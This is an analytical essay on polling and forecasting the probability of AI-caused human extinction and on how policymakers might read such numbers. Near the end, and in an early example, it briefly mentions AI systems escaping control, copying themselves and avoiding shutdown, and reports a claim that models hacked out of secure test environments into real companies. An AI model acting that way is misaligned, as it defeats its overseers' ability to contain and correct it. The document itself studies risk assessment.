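Question 6 follows Stan Pinsent's suggestion, in a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* (2023), to ask for the order of magnitude and then narrow it down. Unlike the institute's idea of comparisons with lightning, this doesn't require people to know how common lightning deaths are.

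Karger and colleagues proposed other tools in 2022. In one, the researcher names a probability and forecasters estimate how many deaths would be that unlikely. Another is a tree of conditional steps. If AI has a 10% chance of escaping control, a 10% chance of then attacking people, and a 1% chance of then killing everyone, the overall probability is 1 in 10,000, but nobody has to judge a number below 1%. These tools are probably too demanding for a short poll, and the conditional tree covers only one route to extinction.

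Professionals who use the Sheffield method train their experts and have them complete a practice exercise. The European Food Safety Authority's first attempt at a Delphi exercise failed after the organisers emailed detailed instructions that some experts evidently hadn't read or understood. Pollsters should expect the public to do no better, so question 1 explains only one idea. Karger and colleagues want forecasters to practise judging probabilities below 1% in simulated worlds, but they acknowledge that skills learned on one subject often don't carry over to another.

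A numeracy test shows whose answers need more caution. The lottery question is adapted from a three-question test in *“R” you getting this?*, a study of how people understand infection rates. The study counted people as highly numerate only if they got all three right. The Berlin Numeracy Test, which appears in *Worry, Risk Perception, and Controllability Predict Intentions Toward COVID-19 Preventive Behaviors*, is harder. In one item, people work out how many times a five-sided die should land on an odd number in 50 throws (the answer is 30). Even four questions can measure this skill only roughly.

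Evidence from a trial of HIV medicines for children supports letting people resolve conflicts between their answers. In *Borrowing information across patient subgroups in clinical trials*, five experts tried different ways of giving the same judgement. They found it helpful to answer in several ways and then adjust, and 13 clinicians later did so in the full exercise. This is encouraging, but these were specialists thinking about their own patients.

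### Does the procedure create the belief it records?

Dawn began by saying that extinction from AI was impossible and ended by giving it a probability of 1 in 5,000. A critic could say she had no such belief until the pollster led her to it. A longer series of questions also leaves more time for what the Forecasting Research Institute calls a "Heisenberg effect", the tendency of questions to inflate tiny probabilities. The procedure could also push answers down, because someone who sees smaller and smaller numbers may think the pollster expects a tiny one.

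O'Hagan has some evidence that the starting number matters. On ten training courses, he asked people for the probability that England and Wales had more than 8 million Muslims in 2011, and the probability that they had more than 2 million. People who saw the 8 million question first gave higher probabilities, on average, for both.

Welsh and Begg's results also depended partly on the procedure. The software started with a range from 0 to 400, which students narrowed to an average width of 264. Students who gave their own ranges made them about 70 to 85 wide. The wider ranges contained the truth more often, but much of their width came from the starting range.

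Simpler questions also make people construct an answer on the spot. The tournament's public sample gave very different answers in its two surveys, and we can't tell from either median how people arrived at their answers. A pollster who assigns starting numbers at random can at least measure their effect. Suppose the median is 1 in 3,000 among people who started at 1%, and 1 in 60,000 among those who started at 1 in 100,000. The starting number has then moved the median by a factor of 20. If the medians differ by only a factor of two, the starting number matters much less.

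The flu study is further evidence that the procedure doesn't simply invent numbers, since invented numbers wouldn't have become better at predicting attitudes and behaviour. But people know a good deal about flu and can do something about it, and there is no similar everyday behaviour for extinction. A guided answer is therefore best treated as what someone says after a few minutes' thought. A pollster who wants to know what people believed beforehand should look at the first answers to question 5, including "I don't know".

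### Reporting the results

A report should give the exact wording, the order of the questions and all the answer options, because a paraphrase can hide whether a question said "could" or "will". It should also show the full distribution of answers, as in this example with invented figures for 1,500 people.

| Chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Don't know, and made no guess | 18% |
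| No chance at all | 11% |
| Above zero but below 1 in a million | 9% |
| From 1 in a million to just under 1 in 10,000 | 14% |
| From 1 in 10,000 to just under 1% | 19% |
| From 1% to just under 10% | 15% |
| 10% or more, other than exactly 50% | 8% |
| Exactly 50% | 6% |

Among the 82% who gave an answer, the median lies between 1 in 10,000 and 1%, and it stays in that range even when people who answered zero or 50% are excluded. The mean is much more sensitive, because answers of exactly 50% alone add about 3.7 percentage points to it. Readers need the shares who answered zero and 50% to judge how many people may have been rounding or giving a focal answer.

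The pollster should publish a separate median for each format and each starting number, without averaging them. The same applies to answers given before and after people resolved a conflict, to answers from people who got the numeracy questions right and those who got them wrong, and to rough guesses. When experts disagree because they have different models of the world, Morgan similarly prefers to show the range of their answers, since a combined figure may not represent anyone's view.

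## How should policymakers read the numbers on AI risk?

Until September 2026, few people outside the AI industry had heard a researcher put a number on the chance that AI will kill everyone. In the second week of that month, Jacob Coxon, who had trained AI models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused the industry of gambling with people's lives. The resignation post drew more than 110 million views on X, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, and within two days members of Congress were quoting a probability of human extinction.

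### Who said what

The probability came from Evan Hubinger, not Coxon. Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), publicly backed Coxon and wrote, "I personally think it is greater than 10 percent within the next decade" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*).

People in the industry call such a figure *p(doom)*, short for "probability of doom". *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) calls the term "suddenly mainstream" and compares using it to making up a number. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board that week, avoided numbers and spoke of "meaningful risk". The table lists these statements with two older estimates that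 Axios repeated in the same week.

| Person | Estimate | Event | Deadline, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacob Coxon | "Could" | AI kills everyone | End of the decade |
| Evan Hubinger | Over 10% | AI kills everyone | Within the next decade |
| Paul Christiano | "Meaningful risk" | Catastrophic and irreversible loss of control | The very near term |
| Geoffrey Hinton, Nobel laureate | 10% to 20% | AI causes human extinction | None |
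| Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None |

No two rows describe the same event with the same deadline, so policymakers can't rank or average the numbers. Nolan calls Hubinger's figure close to the 10% median from the 2022 AI Impacts survey. But that survey question had no ten-year limit and counted permanent disempowerment as well as extinction, so a researcher who answered 10% might give a far lower chance of everyone dying by 2036.

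People also changed Hubinger's estimate when they repeated it. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) quotes "within the next decade" correctly, then restates it as "by 2030". If the yearly risk is constant, a 10% chance over ten years means only about a 4% chance by the end of 2030. *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026) reports Hubinger's view that current risks are low, but adds the condition "without proper safeguards", which isn't in the sentence quoted above. If the 10% applied only without proper safeguards, the overall probability would be lower. Food & Water Watch's petition *Congress: Sponsor the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* attributes the figure to "top AI scientists" and drops the deadline. Dropping the deadline weakens the claim, because a 10% chance of extinction at any time in the future is less alarming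 than a 10% chance within ten years.

### What lawmakers did with the number

Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, mistook two people for one when he wrote that Anthropic's "lead AI safety researcher just resigned" and had given a 10% chance of extinction (Khanna, 2026). Hubinger gave that estimate, but he hadn't resigned. Khanna then listed five measures, including a federal agency like those for nuclear power and aviation, compulsory insurance, and criminal penalties for releasing uncertified models. None of them depends on the figure being 10% rather than 1%.

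Other members of Congress also treated the estimate as an alarm. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) describes dozens of them, mostly Democrats, calling for action. Ted Lieu promoted a bipartisan bill requiring a human-operated "kill switch" in AI systems, and Bernie Sanders promised a bill to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican, wanted a special session. One senior Democrat said anonymously that people who bring "extreme predictions" usually lose credibility, so a high estimate can also make lawmakers less willing to listen to its author. President Trump called the dangers a "hoax", but more than a dozen Republican lawmakers said they took them seriously, according to Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026).

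Axios suggests that researchers and the public interpret "10%" differently. Researchers may use it to mean that they are extremely uncertain, while the public compares it with the risk they would accept from a plane or a drug. To learn which meaning a researcher intends, a lawmaker could ask what evidence would lower the estimate to 1%.

### Expected deaths

An economist doing a cost-benefit analysis would start by multiplying the probability of extinction by the number of people who would die. With a world population of eight billion, a 5% chance means 400 million expected deaths, and a 1 in 30 million chance means about 270. The 5% is the median answer from AI researchers surveyed in 2023, who were asked about extinction or permanent disempowerment. The 1 in 30 million is the median answer from the public sample in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament when it answered in odds.

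Suppose a law would cut the risk by a tenth, and each life is valued at $10 million, a little below the figures that American agencies use. With the 5% estimate, the law saves 40 million expected lives, worth $400 trillion, which is several times the world's yearly output. With the estimate of 1 in 30 million, it saves 27 expected lives, worth $270 million. If the law costs $1 billion, the choice of survey determines whether its benefits exceed its cost.

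Averaging the two estimates doesn't solve the problem, because the higher one dominates the average even when an economist hardly believes it. An economist who thinks each is equally likely to be right gets 2.5%, or 200 million expected deaths. One who gives the 5% estimate only a 1 in 100 chance of being right still gets four million. Anyone who can get a large number into the analysis therefore largely determines its conclusion.

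The mathematician Timothy Gowers makes a similar calculation in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026). He had joined the advisory panel of the Mathematical AI Safety Institute while admitting that he didn't know how worried to be. Gowers argues that if mathematicians can cut the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved is over eight million. That holds if 0.1% means a tenth of a percentage point, but a risk of 1 in 30 million is too small to fall by that much. If it means a thousandth of the existing risk, the expected saving is 400,000 lives at a 5% risk and about a quarter of one life at 1 in 30 million.

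### Should such probabilities inform policy at all?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that policymakers should not rely on these numbers. Insurers can estimate probabilities by counting past accidents, and astronomers, who have few asteroid strikes to count, can calculate them from the laws of physics. Extinction caused by AI has no past cases and no accepted theory to calculate with, so estimates rest on personal judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor call presenting that judgement as a number "pseudo-quantification". They accept that governments have to set priorities, and point out that no government worries much about alien invasion. But they argue that a government that restricts what people may do owes them reasons they can examine, which a statement like "Experts feel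 that it's about 10%" does not provide.

The survey evidence supports their case. The same people's estimates can differ by a factor of 600,000 from one questionnaire to the next, so a policy based on those estimates would depend on which questionnaire was used.

Ezra Karger, who helped run the tournament, replies that probabilities remain part of the debate even when people refuse to state them. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he says that people at congressional hearings on AI already assume the risk is large enough to matter, but rarely say how large. With a published set of estimates, a critic can say "I am much less concerned than the people in this report" and explain why. Karger compares publishing such estimates to the surveys of inflation forecasts that economists have run since the 1960s.

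The comparison has an obvious weakness, since economists find out each year what inflation was. A better argument for Karger's position is a later project in which 22 people, half from each side of the dispute, spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours each on AI risk. The worried group put the risk by 2100 at 25% and the sceptical group at 0.1%, though both thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically important mental work by then. When the organisers extended the period to 1,000 years and widened the outcome to include a halving of the population, the worried group gave 40% and the sceptics 30%. Nobody can check a 1,000-year forecast, and these answers may partly reflect the pull towards the middle of the scale, but the exercise did show that much of the disagreement was about how soon things could go wrong, which few people would have guessed from hearing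 the two sides argue.

In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Molly Hickman (2024), who works at the forecasting platform Metaculus, answers Narayanan and Kapoor directly. She defends probabilities as a complement to scenario planning that also makes people accountable, because over time we can see who predicts AI progress well. Those track records may not go far toward settling the larger question, however. Participants in Karger's project looked for events before 2030 that would bring the two groups together, and the best one they found would be expected to close only about one percentage point of the 25-point gap.

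Narayanan and Kapoor also make a claim about probability when they say that policies restricting AI development are likely to increase the risk of catastrophe. Aryeh Englander, commenting on the essay in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, asked how they could know that if nobody can estimate the risk. But Englander accepted their practical recommendation that governments should choose policies that make sense across a range of estimates. Karger takes a similar position, and concedes that a policymaker can't be expected to rely on a "black box number" from people recruited online. The remaining dispute is whether the range needs numbers at its ends. I think it does, because without them nobody can tell whether a policy makes sense across it.

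### Comparisons within and between surveys

Many of the errors that inflate one survey's answer also inflate the answer it is compared with. Under Costello and Watts's noise formula, if two surveys have the same error rate *d*, the average answer changes by (1 − 2*d*) times the change in belief. With *d* at 10%, a rise in belief of ten percentage points shows up as eight, a modest distortion. Changes between tiny probabilities still don't show up.

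This is why trends are worth following when the pollster keeps the wording fixed. YouGov has used the same wording since 2023 to ask about AI ending the human race, so the rise in concern among liberals is probably real.

Rankings within one survey have the same advantage if *d* is similar for each danger. When YouGov asked 1,128 Americans in August 2025 to pick up to three likely causes of extinction, 55% chose nuclear war, 34% climate change and 26% a pandemic. An official could use that order to decide which danger to explain to the public, but it would be a poor guide to which danger is greatest, since people tend to overrate disasters they can easily picture.

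The size of the gap between political groups depends on the question. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), from a poll taken on 18 to 21 September, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, a gap of 24 points. In that month's Politico poll, the gap between Harris and Trump voters was ten points for "at least moderate" risk and zero for "almost certain". Democrats are more worried on most measures, but a politician can make the gap look large or small by choosing the question.

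Support for specific policies is the most useful of these results because respondents could vote for or against those policies. This support also seems to depend little on beliefs about extinction. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) reports that people backed six AI policies whether or not they worried about catastrophic risk. It also reports that warnings from the heads of AI companies persuaded liberals, but not conservatives, to worry.

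Even so, the options offered to respondents matter. The AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, gave 1,007 likely voters pairs of options in June for its *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026).

| Choice | First option | Second option | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards or no regulation | 78% | 14% | 8% |
| Mandatory standards or a ban on more powerful AI | 66% | 13% | 21% |
| A ban or no regulation | 63% | 20% | 17% |

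Voters preferred a ban to doing nothing, but they preferred standards to a ban. A pollster who asked only about the ban would report a large majority for a policy that 13% of voters would choose over standards. The same caution applies to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026). The article appeared on 10 September, but the sponsors didn't unveil the bill until 23 September, according to ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026), so the voters were judging a description of it. Quinnipiac University mentioned a drawback in its question, and 86% still supported independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", which is stronger evidence of support than answers to a question that mentions only benefits.

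### Likely, but not a priority

The magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026, and 27% said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI. Only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. Jain reports that a quarter of all voters said extinction from AI was likely but did not put AI among their top two issues.

If 27% of voters thought extinction likely and 25% thought so without ranking AI among their top two issues, about 2% thought so and ranked AI in their top two. That is 7% of the voters who thought extinction likely, compared with 5% of everyone else (about 4 voters in 73). Allowing for rounding, the first share could be anywhere from 4% to 11%, and the second from 3% to 7%. Voters who expected extinction were barely more likely than others, if at all, to treat AI as a leading issue, and most of the voters who did treat it as one didn't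 expect extinction.

Lakshya Jain, who directs the magazine's political data, thinks the danger stays theoretical to people until they see it in their own lives. Jain compares it with abortion in the United States, where polls gave little warning of how badly the end of *Roe v. Wade* would hurt Republicans. Voters in the same poll opposed banning automation in most industries. The exceptions were software engineering and manufacturing, the two most exposed to AI.

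The ranking question could also account for much of the gap, since each voter could pick only two issues. A voter who ranks AI third would count as someone who "doesn't care", as The Argument's headline puts it. Blue Rose Research (2026), a polling firm, found that AI ranked 29th of 39 issues in January, although its importance had risen more than that of any other issue over the year.

People may also believe that a disaster is coming but think they can do nothing about it. A contributor to *Don't worry, there's still time to polarize it*, an online discussion of an earlier YouGov poll, points out that over half of young people in one survey thought climate change had doomed humanity, yet support for Europe's green parties did not surge.

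Alternatively, the 27% who called extinction likely may not actually expect it. Respondents face no consequences for calling it likely, and agreement bias may have raised the share. Someone who really thought their house was likely to burn down would give the matter higher priority.

These explanations lead to different predictions. If the danger seems only theoretical to voters, a serious accident should quickly push AI up the rankings. If voters feel helpless, they should rank AI higher once a party offers a plan they believe in. If the 27% is mostly careless agreement, many of those voters would answer differently a month later, which The Argument could check by asking them again. For now, a politician would be unwise to treat the 27% as a voting bloc or to ignore AI because of the 6%.

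### A checklist for headline figures

1. Is the figure a probability, or a share of people?
2. What exactly has to happen, and by when?
3. Which verb was in the question, and did the headline keep it?
4. What answers could people choose, and how many had no opinion?
5. Who answered?
6. Has the pollster asked the identical question before, or asked about other dangers in the same survey?
7. Would the decision change if the true probability were a hundred times lower?

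In a March 2026 YouGov survey, 41% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that a technology will cause the end of the human race, but only 14% were very concerned. The 41% is a share of people, and although "will" is a strong word, they were rating their concern, not the probability. "A technology" also includes nuclear weapons and engineered viruses as well as AI, and the question has no deadline.

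Another 45% were not concerned, and about 14% had no opinion. Among people who had worked in the technology industry, 43% were concerned and 51% were not, so they were about as likely to be concerned as the public as a whole, but less often undecided.

The sixth check rules out reading the 41% as a fall in fear of AI from April 2023, when YouGov's AI question found 46% concerned, because the two questions differ. On the AI version later in 2026, 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives were concerned, both above 41%. In the March survey, far fewer people worried about the end of the human race than about misinformation (84%) or personal privacy (83%). As for the last check, the 41% doesn't show whether the chance is 1% or 0.01%, so a government decision that depends on the difference needs other evidence.

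### Deciding without a precise probability

An economist can run the cost-benefit calculation backwards and ask how high the probability would have to be for a policy to pay for itself. If a law costs *C*, cuts the risk by a fraction *r*, and protects *N* people whose lives the government values at *V* each, it breaks even when the probability is

*p* = *C* ÷ (*r* × *N* × *V*).

With a tenth off the risk, eight billion people and $10 million per life, the results are as follows.

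| Cost of the law | Break-even probability |
|---|---|
| $1 billion | 1 in 8 million |
| $100 billion | 1 in 80,000 |
| $10 trillion | 1 in 800 |

Policymakers don't need to settle whether the risk is 0.38%, as the superforecasters said, or 5%, because both are above the $10 trillion law's threshold of 1 in 800. The sceptics in Karger's project put the risk at 0.1%, so they would reject that law but should accept the $100 billion one, because their estimate is 80 times its threshold. Only the public's answer in odds, 1 in 30 million, would rule out all three laws.

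If policymakers act whenever a risk *plausibly* exceeds the threshold, they need some limit on what counts as plausible. Otherwise the rule would justify defences against alien invasion. One option is to use the estimate of informed sceptics. If their estimate is above the threshold, disagreement over whether the risk is higher doesn't affect the decision. This still relies on judgement, and the sceptics answered in percentages, which may have raised their estimate.

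The fraction *r* is as uncertain as the probability, and it could be negative. Suppose a law has a 60% chance of cutting the risk by a tenth and a 40% chance of raising it by a tenth, perhaps by moving development to less careful countries. The expected cut is then only 2%, and the break-even probability for the $100 billion law rises to 1 in 16,000. If the two outcomes are equally likely, the expected cut is zero and the law isn't worth its cost at any probability of extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to restrictive policies is strongest when a policy might raise the risk, and a better estimate of p(doom) wouldn't resolve it.

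Safety regulators often use a ceiling on individual risk instead. Britain's Health and Safety Executive treats a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of death as roughly the most an industry may impose on a member of the public. Hubinger's estimate works out at about 1% a year, 100 times the ceiling. The superforecasters' 0.38% by 2100 is about 1 in 20,000 a year if the risk is constant, or half the ceiling. Regulators usually set stricter limits, though, where one accident could kill many people. The superforecasters' estimate would justify a $10 trillion law under the break-even rule but count as tolerable under the ceiling. A government should choose its rule before it sees the estimates, because otherwise it could pick the rule that gives the answer it wants.

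Governments can also agree in advance to act when something observable happens. Karger's two groups considered how their estimates of the risk would change if an independent evaluator concluded by 2030 that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. Of the events they considered, this one would change the worried group's estimate the most. The sceptics gave it only about a 1% chance, but said it would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1%. A law that took effect on such a finding could win votes from both sides without either changing its mind about the present danger.

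A law would be hard to draft because it would have to specify which AI behaviors count. Nolan reports that Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic research team, said in September that models from several developers had recently hacked their way out of secure test environments and into real companies. That is close to what the forecasters had in mind, but it differs from a model copying itself or resisting shutdown.
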